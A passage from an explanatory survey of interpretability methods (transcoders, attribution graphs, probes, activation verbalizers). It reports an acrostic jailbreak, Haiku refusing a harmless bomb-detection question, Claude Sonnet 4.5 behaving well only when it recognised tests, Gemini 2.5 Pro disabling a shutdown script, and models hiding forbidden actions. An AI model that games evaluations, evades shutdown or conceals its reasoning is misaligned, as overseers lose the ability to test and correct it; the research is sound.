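Here x_ℓ is the residual stream that the layer reads, a_ℓ holds the strengths of the layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Each matrix W_1→ℓ, W_2→ℓ and so on holds the directions that one layer's features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the prediction error, summed over all layers, plus this sparsity penalty:

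λ Σ tanh(c × length_i × a_i)

The length is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the vectors feature i writes end to end, and c is another setting that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off, so making a strong feature stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The team wanted features to span layers because models often strengthen the same concept several times in a row. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT merged these into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read.

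The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its predictions had an error of about 22%. Errors in early layers also affect later ones, so a model that uses a CLT in place of its MLP layers soon drifts away from the original. When the researchers tried this with a small 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original only half the time. (They had left out easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident.)

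To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a closer copy:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream before each layer, and hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace every MLP layer with the CLT's prediction.
3. At each layer and token, calculate the difference between the prediction and the real MLP output, and add it back as a constant. These corrections become error nodes in the graph.

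On this prompt, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original. It would do so even with a poor CLT, because the error nodes add back whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can't go any further.

### From millions of connections to a readable graph

With attention and rescaling held fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The input to a feature is then a simple sum, and each term in it is one connection in the graph:

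contribution = strength of the source feature × weight of the connection

The weight covers every direct route between the two features, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention patterns. The following example uses invented numbers for a feature that makes the model more likely to say "Austin":

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
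| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **4.5** |

If the feature's threshold is 3, it is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 2.5, and without "say a capital" it would be 2.7, so the feature needs both inputs to activate.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which parts of the graph to keep, the researchers measure how much each node influences the answer along all paths, including indirect ones. In the example, "Dallas" supplies only 9% of the direct input to the "Austin" feature. But "Texas" supplies 44%, and if 90% of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", the total influence of "Dallas" is 9% + 0.9 × 44%, or about 49%. For the whole graph, the calculation is

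B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The matrix A holds the direct shares, ignoring their signs. A² covers two-step paths, A³ three-step paths, and so on. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This usually removes nine out of ten nodes, but many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Researchers then read examples of text on which each feature is active, label the feature, and group features that play the same role, all by hand. For instance, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The researchers treated the three as one because, for this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to group features automatically,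 but no method produced all the groups they needed. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku could do the same, or it could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

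After labelling and grouping the features, Lindsey and colleagues found a path with two steps. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" then together activate "say Austin". The graph also connected "Dallas" features directly to "Austin" features, so Haiku seemed to use a shortcut as well. Grouping the features required judgement. For example, the researchers included a feature that responds mainly to Texas law and government in the "Texas" group, because only the state mattered for this prompt.

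They then tested the account on Haiku by turning down groups of features and observing the effects on the rest of the model. Turning down "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Turning down "say a capital" led Haiku to give answers that weren't capitals.

For the most convincing test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, turned the "Texas" features down and turned the "California" features up, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states also worked, but sometimes the new features had to be stronger.

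This is good evidence that the "Texas" features carry the name of the state to a later step. If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, adding the "California" features wouldn't have produced California's capital. Other parts of the testing are weaker evidence. The method for changing a feature practically guarantees that the features it feeds directly will respond as the graph predicts, so only the later effects and the model's answer are real tests of the graph. The team also had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and in the 18-layer model they chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. However, they fixed the feature labels and groups before seeing any results.

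### The work before and after the graph

Ameisen and colleagues published estimates of what it would cost to train CLTs for two open-weight models on Nvidia's H100 GPUs:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The first estimate agrees with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, so the CLT would have about 67 billion parameters and need 4 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the published figure of 3.8 × 10²⁰. Given the memory needs described earlier for SAE training, those parameters would fill at least 14 GPUs.

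For Haiku, the team trained a CLT with 30 million features on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions. If they matched Gemma 2 9B's, the training would have taken about 32 times as many GPU-hours as the larger CLT in the table, or about 123,000.

Training a CLT also requires more communication between chips than training single-layer transcoders. Each chip does the same amount of arithmetic but sends and receives *n* times as much data, where *n* is the number of layers in the model. The team therefore recommended spending more time measuring and speeding up network operations.

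Later in 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, the nonprofit EleutherAI and a group called Decode compared their attempts to reproduce the method. In their joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that storing the activations for a billion tokens from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. They suggested that most researchers keep a smaller, constantly refilled store instead. They also found that training without shuffling was less stable but made little difference to the final result. Ameisen's team had reported significantly worse results without shuffling, so even experienced groups disagree about which parts of the data system are necessary.

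The two March papers have the same 27 authors, while the study of Mary and John in GPT-2 Small had five. The credits list separate contributions to the methodology, the infrastructure, the interactive interface and the case studies. Lindsey and colleagues considered the interface one of their most important contributions, because the raw graphs weren't much use without it. The project needed people who could design software for exploring thousands of features, a skill that hardly came up in earlier work.

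Lindsey's team reported that once the CLT and the interface exist, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually get the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. But the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they believed they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

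Attribution graphs automate much of the searching that researchers once did by hand. Wang and colleagues had to run new patching experiments to find each group of heads in GPT-2 Small, while an attribution graph shows thousands of possible connections at once. Researchers can also use a graph to find explanations they weren't looking for. When Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line had begun. The researchers had expected Haiku to look for a rhyme when it reached the last word. When they turned down the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

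People still had to interpret features and design tests, and it was easy to make mistakes. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one of these features meant "the sum ends in 5", because it was often active just before numbers ending in 5. When they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They could check every case because the task was simple, but they pointed out that nobody can do this for features related to refusing a request.

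Some researchers have tried to automate this stage too. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that runs test prompts, measures how each feature in a graph responds, and uses fixed rules to classify the feature's role. The joint report listed automated reading of graphs as an open question. In the 2025 work, scale moved most of the hand analysis to after the engineers had trained the CLT and the software had drawn the graph.

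### A refusal nobody expected

In the April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a case that shows how much depends on this later stage. They had been studying a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, which hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". Haiku partly complied. For comparison, they used a prompt that spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one. Haiku refused, as they had expected.

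The graph didn't fit the earlier explanation that Haiku refuses because it recognises a request about making a bomb. In the graph, the features for "bomb" connected directly to features for harmful requests, and the word "make" had almost no influence. If the graph was right, changing "make" shouldn't affect whether Haiku refuses.

Chen and Lindsey replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the prompt into a harmless safety question. Haiku still refused and wrongly described it as a question about creating explosives. It answered "How do I detect a bomb?" normally but refused "How do I detect a B O M B?" Spelling out the word made Haiku more likely to refuse, whatever the question was.

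Anyone with access to Haiku could have run these tests, but the graph gave the researchers a reason to try them. They also had to notice that the word "make" had little influence and realise that this contradicted their published explanation.

Chen and Lindsey couldn't use the graph to explain why Haiku refused, because tracing the early harmful-request features backwards mostly led to error nodes. They guessed that Haiku had learned to refuse similar jailbreaks during training, but found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

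They also found that some of the public graphs could mislead readers. The examples shown for each feature came from an open-source collection of text, and they made a few features seem to respond specifically to requests for making bombs. That would have contradicted the new finding. The researchers had labelled the features using a different, internal dataset, so they tested them on more varied prompts. One of the features responded more strongly to the username "bombayrocks", and to a question about "bomb" as slang, than to "How to make a bomb".

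Someone with only the public examples could have followed every step correctly and still mislabeled the feature. To avoid this, a researcher has to think about what kinds of text the dataset lacks and test the feature on some of them.

### A test on a known circuit

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to the task about the dates of a war, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had analysed by hand in GPT-2 Small. They had found neurons that lower the scores of years before the war's starting year and raise those of later years.

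Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens and made a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The graph contained features that promoted larger numbers, and finding them didn't require the laborious experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed. But the features were less tidy than the neurons. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

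Goodfire had chosen the features from a single prompt and suggested that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The joint report added that narrow features are probably a result of training for sparsity. It compared a graph to a record of one run of a program, because a graph may show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

Addition raises the same problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the circles in the small addition network. A CLT breaks this shape into many features, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues called this "shattering" the geometry. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a researcher who looked only at graphs would probably miss the helix, which is the simpler one.

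### Does a transcoder work the same way as the model?

A more serious criticism is that a transcoder can predict a layer's output perfectly while computing it in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number it receives. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, but replaced 5% of them with a single repeated input whose first three numbers were 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed a feature just for that input, although the layer treats it like any other. Handling the input faithfully takes three active features, while memorising it takes only one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorisation.

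As a possible remedy, Olah penalised differences in how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in their input. In his example, the penalty removed the memorised feature. He presented the work as very preliminary and didn't test it on a language model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, first circulated in February 2026, argues specifically against CLTs. It uses a small hand-built network with two layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer outputs "true" if both pairs differ. A CLT reproduced both layers perfectly using only first-layer features, which worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this CLT would show one step where the network takes two.

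This happens because of how the penalty is calculated. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The concatenation of those four vectors has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have lengths that add up to 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes to many later layers than when each layer has its own features, even if the model computes something new at each layer.

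The same researchers looked for this effect in Gemma 2 2B, using text from a common software licence where the next word is "sell". Single-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and turning these features down made the model write "selling" instead. The CLT had no equivalent features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The researchers said they couldn't be sure which account was right, because nobody knows the true circuit.

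Ameisen and colleagues had warned about this risk in the original paper. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, but the CLT's graph didn't show this. Their own tests gave mixed results. When they removed features from the 18-layer model one at a time, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the graph's predictions. In a broader comparison of the model with its copy, the two responded similarly one layer after a change but diverged quickly over later layers. Single-layer transcoders did about equally well on this test, so switching to them wouldn't solve the whole problem.

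The Dallas result holds up fairly well against this criticism. The researchers did the swap on Haiku itself, and it supports an intermediate step, which a CLT tends to leave out. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because a CLT might create that sort of shortcut by itself.

### Explaining attention

The 2025 graphs also left out much of what attention heads do, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not why the model attended to the earlier one. Researchers could explain this kind of repetition in small models by 2021. Ameisen's team acknowledged that the omission made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

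Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before it converts scores into an attention pattern, a head calculates how relevant one token is to another as

score = qᵀ W k

where q and k are the residual stream vectors of the two tokens, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. An SAE can describe each vector as a sum of features. If q is mainly q₁ + q₂ and k is mainly k₁ + k₂, the score splits into four parts:

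q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + q₂ᵀWk₂

Each part belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most. For the second "Aunt", important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they kept these heads from using the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts.

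They had to do this for roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They suspected that other heads took over when some stopped attending to "Sally", much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small.

The method also helped explain how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. The original graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because there was a "B" in the question. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to options marked by a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to another option changed Haiku's answer.

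For this solution, the researchers needed to know which heads were responsible for each connection, but the number of possible routes between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crossed only one layer. The path between two features then runs through the original MLP neurons again, and its strength is no longer a simple product. A large attention score also doesn't fully explain why a head ignored the other tokens, and researchers still have to look for the features responsible by hand.

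Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes another solution, in which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University includes attention features alongside transcoders in its graphs. Neuronpedia offers these graphs for the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B. Anthropic researchers have used the feature pairs to study individual heads. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread examines a head that helps with rhyme. An ordinary induction head matches the current token to an earlier copy, but this one uses a feature for the "ea" sound to connect "gleam" to the end of a line that finished with "dream".

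## Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, the same month Anthropic published its attribution graphs, members of the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that a much simpler tool outperformed SAEs on a practical task. Much of the field's data engineering existed to train SAEs and related models, so it was no longer clear how long researchers would need that skill.

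### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. A request counted as harmful even if the user had disguised it with a jailbreak and the model had complied. The team chose this task because it mattered to people outside interpretability and SAEs seemed likely to do well on it.

The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and compared two kinds of classifier. An ordinary linear probe reads the residual stream directly, while an SAE probe reads the strengths of a few features:

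linear probe: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅₈₄x₃₅₈₄ + b

SAE probe: score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b

The x values are the 3,584 numbers in the activation. The f values are the strengths of k features, which the researchers picked for how well each separated harmful from harmless examples. Training sets the weights w and the offset b.

The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses 3,584 numbers, so it can fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few features, each representing a clear concept such as violence, should be less likely to do so.

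They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets. In the training set, for example, some harmful requests asked the model to play a character in a coming-of-age show, and some harmless ones quoted a harmful text but asked only how many words it contained. The main test set used two different jailbreaks, and some of its harmless requests asked the model to repeat a text in capitals.

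The team measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where the team had expected it to have an advantage.

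The researchers suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training data contained no replies from the chat model. Training them further on conversations helped, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations took more compute and did no better.

They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, because the reconstructions lacked information that the probe needed. If these are differences in AUROC, the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe misranked on unfamiliar prompts rose from at most one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

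### Was it a fair test?

Smith and colleagues gave several possible explanations and guessed that more than one was right. Harmful intent may depend on too many concepts for a handful of features to capture. The SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them imprecisely. They may also have learned both the real and the accidental differences between the datasets, in which case an SAE probe could rely on either. Better training could fix an imprecise SAE, but it wouldn't help if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts.

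Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a classifier using only a few of its features might not work better on unfamiliar data. Neel Nanda replied that the experiment was only one reason he had changed his mind, along with several failed applications and the known defects of SAEs. He would have accepted a slightly worse result from SAEs, but he thought a large gap meant that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

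The team also pointed out that the comparison slightly favored the linear probe, which benefited from a discovery made with an SAE. Early in the project, the researchers looked at the SAE features that best separated the two training datasets and found one for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed differences like this before the final comparison.

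Other researchers had mostly similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues report that this study covered a wide variety of datasets and that SAE probes had an advantage only when many labels were wrong or, possibly, when there were few examples. The study isn't fully independent evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. The safety lab Apollo Research also found that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting deception. The main exception was an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, in which SAEs had a slight advantage.

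In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni's team wrote that promising results for SAEs had misled them several times. The improvement disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative method. Finding such an alternative takes broad knowledge of ordinary machine learning and some willingness to disprove one's own result, but not a cluster of GPUs.

### High scores from random networks

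The usual measures of SAE quality couldn't settle the argument. In early 2025 Thomas Heap and three colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the features scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from trained transformers. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, extended Bricken and colleagues' result with scrambled weights to larger models.

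A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained a similar share of the variance, but that alone doesn't show that they found the right features. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than this artificial data.

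Averaging over an SAE's features can hide a further problem. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 features, of which 3,584 simply copy the 3,584 numbers in the activation, and each of the others responds to one pair of words. About 97% of the features would be easy to label, but the remaining 3% would do almost all of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues used an example like this to argue that researchers should give more weight to features that are active more often. They also wanted researchers to spend less effort on small improvements in reconstruction and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

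### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025 the team applied the same lesson to the rest of its research. Nanda, Smith and colleagues proposed the following procedure in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*:

1. Choose a goal that would help make future AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests.
2. Find a task on current models that measures progress towards that goal. The team calls this a proxy task.
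3. Try the simplest methods first, including rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning and training a linear probe.
4. Develop something more complicated only if these fail, and compare it with them.

Researchers may also start from curiosity, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. They then look for a proxy task to check their findings.

Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team therefore weakened this recognition by changing the model's activations:

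h_new = h − α (h_test − h_real)

Here h_test is an activation from a prompt that describes a test, h_real is an activation from a prompt that describes a real conversation, and α sets the strength of the change. With this change, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, which used a single pair of prompts. But Lindsey's team needed access to the internals of an unreleased commercial model, which few others had.

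Another investigation relied on reading the model's reasoning and changing its prompt, without using its internals. In a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

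In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve the measured quality of SAEs. He thought SAEs were good at suggesting explanations when researchers didn't know what to look for. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, probes and simple subtractions worked better.

The programme favours people who can choose a useful problem, think of several explanations and design a test to distinguish them. Nanda's team saw little difference between planning a good activation patching experiment and choosing the right small change to a prompt. Wang and colleagues had used the same skill on GPT-2 Small when they wrote sentences in which the name and position clues conflicted. But Nanda's team no longer thought GPT-2 Small was a good place to start, because its quirks might not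 carry over to modern models. The team also expected the new approach to suit researchers outside the large companies, since simple methods tend to need less computing power and infrastructure.

Google DeepMind hadn't given up SAEs altogether. It released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month. In a companion post on research areas, it still listed SAEs among the tools for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour.

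Lindsey's team worked less methodically. According to Nanda and his co-authors, Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but not very helpful while he was looking for one. They thought his team's approach worked partly because the team had excellent judgement, and partly because it was among the first to study each new model and could read records of its training. A beginner can learn to train a linear probe in an afternoon, but that kind of judgement takes years to develop, and access to new models and their training records depends on where a person works.

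### Sparse autoencoders in safety audits

Anthropic's use of SAEs in 2026 fits Nanda's description of what they are good at. Der, Kamath and Thompson described the usual process in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look at which features were active. Some of these features may point to a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use the features as probes on other conversations or include them in an attribution graph.

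The difficulty is the number of features. If 100 are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 feature activations to look through, and many of them concern grammar or individual words. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic narrowed the search by comparing contrasting prompts, but still found it unwieldy to study conversations this way.

They averaged the residual stream of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn, meaning everything the user or the model says before the other replies. They then trained an SAE on the averages and compared it with an ordinary SAE. In the example above, this method would leave about 100 active features for the entire reply.

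In one test conversation, the model answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

The averages also lose detail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to identify a turn among ten candidates using only the turn's features, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the turn-averaged one. But when it judged which features described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. Both results depend on a language model's judgement, and the researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

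### The case for understanding more

Nanda's team admitted that ambitious reverse-engineering might still work with more time and investment, but saw few signs that it would. SAE errors and backup components remained obstacles. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so the computation that matters may extend over thousands of tokens.

The simplest methods may stop working, which is one argument for looking further inside models. The investigation of Gemini's shutdown behaviour succeeded because the problem was visible in the model's written reasoning. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and concluded that monitoring activations had become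 more urgent.

Marks made a different argument, about problems for which nobody can collect the right training data. Suppose a model has learned to tell people what they already believe, and researchers want it to say what it thinks is true. On any question where the person is right, the two answers are the same. If researchers can't find enough questions where they differ, they can't train a probe to tell the two behaviours apart. A tool that identifies concepts without labelled examples might let them see which one the model is using.

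Marks had tried something similar on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. His team removed the gender-related features without labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks thought his general argument still held, but he became less confident that the method would work on harder cases.

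Both arguments support studying activations, but neither requires researchers to explain a model completely. Marks thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, rough and partial versions should be useful already. The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, rejected this middle position and wanted researchers to commit either to understanding a model or to improving a measurement. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is a good counterexample to Yogesh's view, because the researchers understood only a little of what the model was doing and still repaired a broken safety test.

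Lindsey attributed Anthropic's own move away from full decomposition less to failed SAE experiments than to incidents in which Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted, and they needed to explain the answer to the public.

### Models that put activations into words

People or another model must work out what each feature in an SAE means. Several newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly. In December 2025 Anthropic presented activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. A researcher gives the oracle an activation as part of its input and asks about it in English.

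To train a model this way, researchers need many activations paired with questions and correct answers. Much of the work is building a varied dataset and checking whether the oracle can answer questions unlike those it was trained on, which is more like improving a chatbot than training a dictionary.

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, don't need labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model under study:

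text = AV(x)

x̂ = AR(text)

The first copy, the activation verbalizer (AV), turns an activation x into a written description. The second, the activation reconstructor (AR), receives only the description and produces a reconstruction, x̂. Training aims to make x̂ as close to x as possible, as in an SAE, but the information passes through readable text instead of a few active features. Because the text consists of separate words, gradients can't pass through it to the verbalizer. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates descriptions and training makes the successful ones more likely.

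This process doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description that mentions Houston might help rebuild an activation about Dallas, because both cities suggest Texas. Yogesh raised this objection too, warning that the verbalizer's output can include made-up versions of the thoughts that someone is trying to monitor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged that training didn't explicitly encourage faithful explanations, and they checked important findings with other methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with NLAs did better than agents with alternative tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Nanda's team had asked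 for this kind of practical comparison. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the study that found little use for SAE probes, was one of the three lead authors.

### Small circuits again

OpenAI tried changing the model itself. In November 2025, a team including Leo Gao, who had led the work on the GPT-4 SAE, published *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuit was often small enough for a person to follow one connection at a time.

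This work calls for many of the skills that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small, such as choosing a narrow task, tracing a computation by hand and testing the explanation. Researchers also have to know how to train an unusual kind of network. Making these networks more readable makes them less capable. Gao and his colleagues found it difficult to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Nanda's team saw no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough for the largest models.

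### How much engineering is left without SAEs?

A linear probe needs almost none of the data engineering that went into Gemma Scope. If the researchers keep one activation per prompt, the 4,046 training examples for harmful intent take up

4,046 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 58 million bytes

or 58 megabytes. For a single site in the same model, the Gemma Scope team stored about two million times as much. Turn-averaged SAEs also reduce storage, because a million turns from Qwen fill only about 14 gigabytes. Some other recent tools depend more on mathematics than on either storage or large training runs. To build the J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted activations into clusters, calculated how later layers respond to small changes in each cluster, and combined the results.

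Using a probe as a permanent monitor is harder because someone has to read the right activation from a busy inference server without slowing it down. Goodfire had to solve this problem for Kimi K2 Thinking. The probe itself adds little computation, only a few thousand multiplications per token for Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind recommends probes for monitoring in its companion post because they reuse calculations that the model performs anyway.

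NLAs need more computing power than many SAEs. At 16 bytes per parameter, fully training two copies of a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 290 gigabytes of memory, compared with 15 gigabytes for one of Gemma Scope's SAEs with 131,072 features. The verbalizer also has to generate many descriptions during training, whereas Goodfire could avoid generating text.

SAEs and transcoders therefore created most of the demand for people who could store and shuffle petabytes of activations. Other methods also need people who can train large networks across many chips and work inside inference servers, and NLAs require them to know reinforcement learning as well. A researcher who wants to test one idea with a probe can do without most of these skills if the model is small enough to run or someone else has made its activations available.

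## What Anthropic's job advertisements asked for, 2024 to 2026

Job advertisements give some idea of which skills a company finds hard to recruit and how many it expects one person to have. Anthropic has advertised interpretability jobs since at least 2023 and has rewritten the advertisements several times, so the versions can be compared.

The advertisements are imperfect evidence. They describe the applicants Anthropic wanted, who may differ from the people it hired, and Anthropic encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every requirement. The company also reused old text. In January 2026 it was still calling the attribution graphs of March 2025 its most recent work. A sentence may have stayed the same for two years only because nobody revised it, so the changes are more informative.

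### Engineers for thousands of chips

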